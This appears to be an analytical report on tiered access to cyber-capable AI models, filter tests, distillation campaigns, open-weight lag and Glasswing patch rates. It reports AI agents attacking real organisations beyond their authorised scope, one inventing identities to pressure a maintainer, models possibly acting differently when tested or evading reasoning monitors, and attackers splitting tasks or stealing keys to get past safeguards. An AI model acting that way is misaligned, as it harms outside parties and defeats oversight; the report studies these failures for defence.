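Anthropic tested the filters by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten tasks from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of cyber operations with several stages. The model made five attempts at each task under each configuration, 50 in all. Help Net Security reports the results for the three configurations with filters, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the success rate without safeguards:

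| Configuration | Attempts blocked | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General access | 50 of 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 | 8% |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 | 68% |
| No safeguards | – | – | 67.6% |

Under general access, the filter stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, it stopped 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, it blocked nothing, and the model did as well as it did without safeguards. The 67.6 percent figure probably comes from a different number of attempts, since 67.6 percent of 50 is not a whole number. ETV Bharat treats it as representing Specialized Access.

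All four attempts that got through under Defense Access succeeded, although the model succeeds only 67.6 percent of the time without safeguards. At that rate, four independent attempts would all succeed about 21 percent of the time, so the result may be luck, or the filter may have missed some of the easier tasks.

The test shows that the filters can distinguish between tiers, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. It has only ten tasks, and if all five attempts at each task began with the same prompt, the perfect result under general access covers only ten opening prompts. A real attacker who was blocked could reword the request, claim a harmless purpose, or ask for one small part at a time.

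Suppose each rewording had an independent 2 percent chance of getting past the filter. An attacker who could try 100 times would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If monitoring closed the account after 20 attempts, the chance would fall to about 33 percent, and the attacker would need a new account to continue. The filter's success rate against a fixed set of prompts therefore matters more when account monitoring limits how many times an attacker can try.

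For Red Team users, the filters provided no protection on these tasks, as intended. Safety then depends almost entirely on Anthropic approving the right people, on those people keeping their accounts secure, and on monitoring. ETV Bharat reports that the results made Anthropic confident it could safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. The results support that conclusion better for Defense Access than for Red Team Access, because testing prompts cannot reveal whether an approved tester is honest.

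The published results also cover only one model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 completed 76.3 percent of CyScenarioBench, so an attack that got past the filters would be somewhat more likely to succeed with that model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI divides its access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Red covers exploit validation and authorised security testing, and offers models that OpenAI trained for cyber security.

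OpenAI checks applicants much as Anthropic does. It verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires legal attestations, according to Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. Since 1 September 2026, people with individual Daybreak accounts have also had to use hardware security keys, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*.

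OpenAI's figures for August show why it trains separate models instead of just relaxing its filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes Daybreak Blue as providing GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, the protections outside the model. Sol still completed only 2 percent of requests for advanced work through Daybreak Blue, barely more than it did for the public, apparently because the model itself had learned to refuse them. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all such requests.

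With GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, Daybreak Blue users got far more help with exploits than the public did. The comparison shows that a tier's name is a poor guide to what its users can get, because OpenAI can change the model behind it. It doesn't show how much of the change came from looser safeguards, because the requests in the Astra test may have been easier than the August ones.

### GPT-6 Cyber

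On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to include the rest over the following weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). A criminal who stole a customer's credentials would therefore also need to connect from one of the customer's networks.

OpenAI trained the model to find vulnerabilities, test how attackers could exploit them and help write fixes. It also trained the model to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had asked them to attack it. A bank that wants the model to test its own web server doesn't want it to break into a supplier whose software runs there.

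In the ExploitGym variant with off-limits services, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked those services in 5.51 percent of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 percent of runs, and in none when OpenAI added its safety instructions.

This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to real use. OpenAI worries that the model may recognise such a test and behave differently outside it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. The test also draws on the Hugging Face incident, as did a simulation used in the model's training, according to The Vanguard USA. GPT-6 Cyber may therefore have learned to behave better in that situation than in others it will meet on a bank's network.

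OpenAI has added monitoring for actions outside a user's authorisation and strengthened its defences against stolen credentials, and it still blocks some high-risk requests. It also recommends that customers run the model in a sandbox, review what it does and keep a person in charge of high-risk work, according to Help Net Security.

For critical infrastructure, OpenAI has created a separate Daybreak Red group for defenders and worked with Dragos, a security firm that specialises in operational technology. The two companies tested the protections in a controlled laboratory, using permissive models and requests that escalated from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and issuing unauthorised commands to devices. Help Net Security gives no figures for how often the protections worked.

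Dragos also tested a frontier model on a simulated power plant, giving it almost no instructions. Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said the model distinguished the industrial equipment from the office computers and found two zero-days in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed protection settings and the logic for opening circuit breakers. An attacker normally has to steal such site-specific information, so an operator has good reason to limit what even an approved tester can ask the model to do.

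### Early access to an open-weight model

Tiers can also be temporary. On 6 October 2026, the French developer Mistral announced that it would give its Mistral Large 4 model to cyber security experts and government bodies before publishing the weights on 27 October. According to Min, these early users would get a version with fewer restrictions than ordinary users would, so they could test its attack and defence capabilities.

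The early users had a head start of at most three weeks. A bank could use the time to scan its own code and fix what it found, but three weeks is little help if the flaw is in a supplier's product. Unlike Anthropic, Mistral couldn't extend the head start after publication if the testers found the model more dangerous than expected.

### The cost of false blocks

A false block occurs when a filter stops work that the developer wants to allow. Even an accurate filter can cause many false blocks, because most users are honest. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are malicious, and a filter catches 99 percent of them but also blocks 1 percent of harmless requests. It stops 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of its blocks affect honest users.

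Anthropic accepts that its safeguards will block some harmless requests. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The figure includes biology and other restricted subjects, and a security team would probably be blocked more often than the average user. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless work.

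These blocks matter most when a defender is short of time. An analyst studying malware during a break-in may paste in real attack code and trigger the filter. The analyst then has to reword the request, accept a weaker model's answer or do the work by hand while the intruder is still active. Approval reduces this problem, but Anthropic warns members of every tier that permitted work may still be blocked.

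Mowshowitz considers the drawback acceptable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argues that users shouldn't compare Fable with an unrestricted Mythos, because Anthropic would never have sold that to everyone. Without the safeguards, he writes, users would get the weaker Opus all the time instead of 5 percent of the time. This is a good argument for releasing Fable, but it doesn't show that 5 percent was the right rate.

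Anthropic's safeguards seem to have become less disruptive since then. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60 percent fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks doesn't confirm that they are, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block less. To check, independent testers would have to try to get past the safeguards on both versions.

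Providers can also reduce false blocks by limiting what the model may return instead of trying to judge the user's purpose. Companies with a Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos models in Claude Security, a product that scans their code, even if they haven't joined the verification programme. It returns findings and suggested patches but refuses to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. A bank can use it to find flaws in its own code without proving that it employs a red team, but not to check whether an intruder could chain those flaws together on its live network.

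### The privacy cost of monitoring

When a bank uses a Mythos model for security work, its requests may contain source code, details of unpatched flaws or evidence from a recent break-in. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Anyone who stole those records might learn how to attack the bank before it fixes its systems. The bank also has to consider whether its contracts and privacy obligations allow it to send customers' data to an outside company.

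OpenAI lets customers opt out of having their use of Daybreak train its models, according to The Vanguard USA. The opt-out doesn't resolve concerns about storage, because a company can store a request without training on it.

Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automatically monitors prompts and answers, which stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Help Net Security reported that it was in private testing in November 2026 with customers including the investment firm Bridgewater and the payments company Stripe. Until it is generally available, organisations already allowed to use Mythos or Fable without data retention can continue doing so for internal work in the verification programme. Other banks have to accept data retention or run an open-weight model on their own machines.

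## What harm can still occur while access is restricted?

People can still do harm with a restricted model by getting past its safeguards, misusing approved access, stealing an account or the model's files, or training another model on its answers. A model can also attack someone without a customer asking it to. When preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI treated malicious users and a model acting without authorisation as separate dangers that each need safeguards. Access restrictions are aimed at malicious users.

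### Why is harmful intent hard to detect?

Suppose someone gives a model the source code of the file server from the earlier example and asks it to find a flaw, prove that the flaw is real and fix it. The request might come from the program's maintainer, a bank that uses the program, or a criminal who downloaded the public code. The same answer would serve all three, but the criminal would ignore the fix and keep the proof to use in an attack.

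A user's history is of limited help in deciding whom to trust, because the same person can do both honest and criminal work. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money for not publishing it. One claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker had a record that might impress someone vetting applicants for a higher tier of access.

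An attacker can also divide a large task into innocent-looking parts, as the GTG-1002 spies did. A group in northern Yemen used the same method to develop missiles, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). The group had Claude write guidance and flight-control code in separate conversations, so that no single request revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked only some of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

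A developer can look for a pattern across many requests, but the pattern may be hard to detect. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and an intruder is only 1.2 times as likely as an honest tester to send each request in an attack. The developer can then learn almost nothing from a single request. If each request counts as independent evidence, 40 of them multiply the odds by 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,500, and the chance that the account belongs to an intruder rises to about 13 percent, which would justify a closer look but hardly a ban. If the attacker spreads the 40 requests evenly over four accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.06 percent.

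Anthropic concluded from the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse that technical skill no longer separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. How users organise the model's work matters more. This is a reason to monitor whole campaigns, which a developer can do only if it can link the accounts involved.

### Do layered protections work?

Developers reply that they don't depend on any one safeguard. An attacker has to get past the model's refusals, the classifiers and account monitoring, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators ban abusive accounts and use what they learn to improve its safeguards.

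A request that looks legitimate to the model will often look legitimate to a classifier and a human reviewer too, so all three layers can miss the same attacks. If each layer missed 10 percent of attacks, one in ten would get past all three when they missed the same ones, compared with one in 1,000 when their mistakes were independent.

Some evidence suggests that protections make abuse harder. Unwire.hk reports that the Chinese AI developer Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber skills of Claude Fable, but moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 after Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections. Zhipu wanted training data and was not attacking a network, but the case shows that safeguards can push a determined user towards a weaker model. This was the only misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model in Anthropic's September report, although Anthropic can report only what it detects.

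The protections on Anthropic's other models did not prevent several serious thefts. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic found and disrupted these operations, but only after the attackers had taken the data.

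Closing an account doesn't disable what its owner has already built with the model. According to unwire.hk, a consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so it kept working when Anthropic cut off the account. An exploit developed with a model would likewise still work after the developer lost access to that model.

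The developers are therefore right that layers make abuse harder and easier to notice. Whether they prevent harm depends on how soon someone notices the abuse, and a theft that takes a few hours leaves little time to notice it.

### Approved users and stolen accounts

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview failed in a small way. Members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, and information leaked from an AI training company also helped the group, according to Fortune (2026). The group reportedly still had access about two weeks later.

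The group's live demonstration is good evidence that it could use the model. The claim that it did not use the model for cyberattacks is weaker, because it comes from one unnamed person. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. The case shows that even when a developer limits access to a short list of partners, more people may get access than it intended. No harm is known to have followed, but a criminal could have done a lot of damage in two weeks with a model that sometimes writes an exploit in an hour.

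There seems to be no publicly documented case of a vetted member of Anthropic's or OpenAI's access programme deliberately using that access for an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programmes are new and misuse by an approved tester looks much like approved work. The ringleader of the Korean gang that allegedly hacked 90 organisations had once run mock attacks for a security company, so professional experience doesn't rule out crime.

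Expanding the programme helps more defenders, but it will also let in more dishonest people. If one approved user in 10,000 would sell an exploit to criminals, a programme with 4,000 users has about a one in three chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰), and a programme with 100,000 users would include about ten on average. Vetting can lower the rate, and a developer that knows its users' names can help police find the culprit, but each expansion still adds some risk.

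An attacker who steals access to a model doesn't need to pass the vetting. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI API keys during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. These incidents didn't involve Mythos models, so they don't show that the stricter login rules for higher tiers fail.

Resale causes a similar problem, because the developer knows the reseller but not the person typing the requests. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required services that give others direct access to its models to get approval first, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). Such a rule mainly binds companies that want to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi chatbot, of using 5,380 fraudulent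 accounts to pass almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

### Stolen model files

A developer has no more control over a stolen model than over an open-weight one. The US think tank CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage among the ways a rival can catch up with the leading AI developers.

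Limits on customers do little to prevent theft of a model's files. Approved partners normally use the model over a network, while the files stay on computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Restriction may make the files more tempting, since a thief can't buy the same capability. Ordinary security protects the files. By July 2025, OpenAI was keeping internal systems offline unless staff had explicit approval to connect them, restricting employees to projects they were cleared for, and using biometric checks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

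No public report appears to document the theft of a frontier model's files in 2026. This is weak evidence that no theft occurred, because a careful spy would try to leave no trace. A thief would need expensive hardware to run the model, so theft is more useful to a state than to a small gang.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is done without the consent of the teacher's developer. The student can learn the teacher's skills, but it doesn't come with the teacher's classifiers and account monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the legitimate uses of distillation make it hard to find the right limits.

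The reported distillation campaigns are large. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). By September it was accusing seven developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

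OpenAI said on 20 November that it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week and that the pace rose considerably over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to copy its models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers, to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. In one July campaign, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days that were meant to expose this reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded, and it wasn't sure whether a single actor was behind them. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

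OpenAI has studied how much a teacher model's hidden reasoning adds to a student model's hacking ability. It trained copies of the same student on the teacher's coding and defensive security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what ordinary users see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, OKdiario reports, it did better only with the largest amount of computing OpenAI tested, and did worse with less. OpenAI takes this as a sign that hiding the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber skills, but the mixed result supports a modest effect at most.

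Even when a developer hides a model's reasoning, rivals can still train their own models on its visible answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* acknowledges that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may learn skills that also apply to attacks. This is plausible, because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A filter that blocks every request for an exploit would therefore not stop a rival from acquiring some of the underlying ability.

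OpenAI's newest defences look strong in its own tests. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a campaign of 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,640 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one. Real campaigns may use methods that OpenAI didn't test.

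Better protection at one company may also lead distillers to copy another company's models instead. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic said early evidence suggested its safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. The article's anonymous sources claim that Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's output to train their latest models. One of these is an upgraded version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the model that the attacker used against South Korean banks. If the claim is right, copying has improved a family of models that attackers already favour. Nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm the claim.

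Restricting a model makes it harder to copy, because distillation requires many of the model's answers and only a few accounts can collect them. According to unwire.hk, the Chinese developers in Anthropic's September report all targeted publicly available models, and none targeted the Mythos series.

### Harm without a malicious customer

Models under test have also attacked real organisations although nobody wanted them to. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cyber tests and found that Claude models had reached the systems of three organisations. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model accessed a production database, another published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another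 Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic had found a fourth case by September.

Some of these incidents began with testers' mistakes. Testers at Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test gave them access. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment.

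A mistaken belief about the test explains less of what happened at AISI that month. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe.

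AISI found no resulting harm, and it can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The testers had not told the models how they could use the internet, and a faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible to complete without breaking its rules. But the agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the misbehavior.

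In September, AISI published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, this time in a simulation with no connection to live systems. With its cyber classifiers off, the model completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Supply-chain attacks reach victims through software they rely on. When AISI stated the limits more explicitly, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets. It often asked for permission first, and when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

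By contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket. OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be true if their tests gave the models different opportunities to overstep. In that case, a perfect score on one test is poor evidence that a model will respect limits in a new situation. AISI's figure may also misrepresent how GPT-6 Astra would behave on a live network, because the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and acted differently.

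Limits on customers do not address these incidents, because the people running the models were developers and trusted testers, whom any access programme would approve first. Capability tests usually run with safeguards off, so a model that no customer can use may still run without filters inside a laboratory. The remedies are isolated networks, monitoring that can stop a run in progress, and clear rules about scope. AISI is introducing stricter network controls and live monitoring for its cyber ranges.

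Monitoring a model's reasoning may become less reliable. Mowshowitz notes that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

Restriction could still reduce such accidents outside the laboratory, since fewer organisations would run powerful agents with few filters. But approved users would still have access to such agents. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block unsanctioned attacks, so an ordinary customer may be better protected in this respect than an approved one.

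### Which routes does restriction close?

In the table, "exposes" means that restriction makes the abuse easier for the developer to notice or trace, possibly after the damage.

| Route to harm | Effect of restriction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user asks directly for an exploit | Mostly prevents | The filters block the request or a weaker model answers it |
| A user gets past the safeguards | Slows, and often exposes | Repeated attempts cost time and attract attention, but detection may come after the theft |
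| An approved user misuses access | Exposes | The developer knows who the user is, but the misuse resembles permitted work |
| A thief uses an account, or a company resells access | Slows | Higher tiers have stricter login rules, but the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer |
| A thief takes the model's files | Does not affect | The files stay with the developer, whose security has to protect them |
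| A rival trains another model on the answers | Slows | A restricted model gives a rival fewer answers, but harmless answers from public models also teach useful skills |
| A model attacks outsiders during a test | Does not affect | Developers and trusted testers run the model with safeguards off |
| A model exceeds an approved user's instructions | Slows | Fewer organisations run such agents, but those that do have fewer filters |

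## Do defenders gain enough before others have the same capability?

Some defenders do. Companies that own their code and pay people to maintain it have fixed hundreds of flaws within weeks of getting a restricted model. But volunteers who maintain open-source software have fixed only a small share of the flaws that models found, and operators of industrial equipment often can't install a fix before attackers are likely to have a similar model.

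### What counts as a head start

A defender's useful head start is the time until attackers can get a comparable model, minus the time the defender needs to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. If attackers get such a model after 150 days and the fix is in place after 60, the head start is 90 days. If the fix takes 200 days, attackers have 50 days to use the model against a machine that is still exposed.

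A defender's head start runs from the day it gets access to the model, not from the day the developer announces it. Suppose that by 7 September 2026, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, attackers could match it. The first partners would have had five months to prepare. An organisation that joined in the June expansion would have had about three, and one that Anthropic approved under the October verification programme would have got access a month after attackers had the same capability.

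Some attackers wait longer than others for the same capability. The forum members got into Mythos Preview on its first day. A gang that wants to run a model without a developer watching probably has to wait for an open-weight one, so the best available estimates measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI tests an open-weight model, finds the closed model that performed about as well on the same tests, and counts the months between their release dates.

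AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the networks.

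This measurement is coarse because leading closed models come out months apart. An open model that falls between two of them can look three months closer or further behind, depending on which one it resembles more. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

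The lag between open and leading models can shorten without open models catching up in ability. At AISI's earlier estimate, the length of task a leading model can complete doubled every eight months, so a model 6 to 10 months behind would manage tasks 42 to 59 percent as long as the leader's. At the later estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, a model 4 to 7 months behind would manage 36 to 55 percent, so the gap in ability would be about the same or slightly wider. Defenders are still worse off, because they have fewer months before any given capability becomes freely available.

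Open models are also cheap to run. At list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

### Was Anthropic's forecast right?

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. AISI's lag of four to seven months, counted from the April announcement, gives an earlier range of August to November 2026. However, AISI cautioned that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

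OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests that spring, so part of Anthropic's forecast had already come true when the company made it. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and the danger Anthropic described depends on someone releasing such a model without them.

The best early evidence of how soon others catch up comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July and planned to publish as an open-weight model within two weeks. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6 averaged close to that, at 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this network. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, and the best American models averaged 28.5 by summer.

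Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. In ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, but it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Three months after Mythos Preview, an open-weight model could occasionally complete a whole attack on a weak network but couldn't yet use a browser flaw to take control of its target.

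This result shows that the gap still existed in July, though a later open model may have closed it. In December, the NCSC's Peter Haigh was still using a lag of 4 to 6 months. Help Net Security reported that he expected open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Astra began reaching customers in September 2026, so his lag would put the date between January and March 2027, although his forecast also allows for a date later that year. A planning assumption of five months would fall in the middle of most of these estimates.

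### What did Project Glasswing find?

The answer also depends on how fast defenders work. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about six weeks after the project's launch, it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's figure is especially informative because it counts fixes and most copies of Firefox update themselves.

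Paul Chichester of the NCSC described a similar gain in speed. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, he said models were finding flaws in government systems that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

Anthropic published larger totals in October. CNA reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. Punto Informatico reported that developers had released over 9,300 patches.

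Dividing 9,300 patches by about 134,500 flaws gives 7 percent, a sign that partners found flaws much faster than they fixed them. It isn't a reliable repair rate, because it isn't clear that the two numbers cover the same flaws. The partners' count of flaws ends in July, while the count of patches seems to run until October. One patch can also remove several flaws, and a company can repair its own website without releasing a patch. If each patch fixed one serious flaw, developers would have repaired about 28 percent of the 33,000 serious flaws.

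Only 33 organisations supplied the data, according to Punto Informatico, and Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. About 200 organisations were in the project or joining it after June, roughly six times the number that answered, so the estimate is reasonable if the others found as many flaws on average. They may have found fewer, because many joined only in June and a company with little to report has less reason to answer a survey. A few giant software companies may also have found most of the reported flaws, which average 3,900 per respondent. The partners verified their own findings, and Anthropic, which sells the model, published the total.

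### Why have maintainers fixed so few open-source flaws?

The evidence is better for open-source software, because Anthropic (2026) publishes how many of its findings have reached each stage. These were the figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
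| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Here the patches are for the reported flaws, so the repair rate is about 12 percent. It may be slightly higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

The first delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw, while an outside firm reproduces it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, and others are real flaws that nobody has had time to report. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without outside review, sometimes because they asked for everything at once.

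The next delay comes at the maintainers' end, and many of them are volunteers. Even before Glasswing began, AI agents were flooding them with vague or mistaken reports, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch, but 455 of the 530 reported by then had no patch. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases. Many of the unpatched bugs were still within the 90 days that finders usually give maintainers before publishing a flaw. That period alone could use up three months of a five-month lead.

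Progress since then has been slow. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, noted 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard around the beginning of September. By 2 November there were 629, an increase of about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to patch the other 4,458 flaws already reported to them. They won't have to patch all of those, because some reports are wrong or describe bugs that don't matter.

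Such reports can create a lot of work for software maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, received 45 from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

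Outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of reviewed findings, which seems hard to reconcile with Stenberg's experience. His project may be unusual, and his batch may have included unreviewed reports. The rate also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). It therefore measures only whether a bug is real, while maintainers also need to know whether it is new and worth fixing.

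Claude also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. If partners relied on Claude's ratings, the October figure of 33,000 serious flaws could be much too high.

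### How strong is the case against Glasswing?

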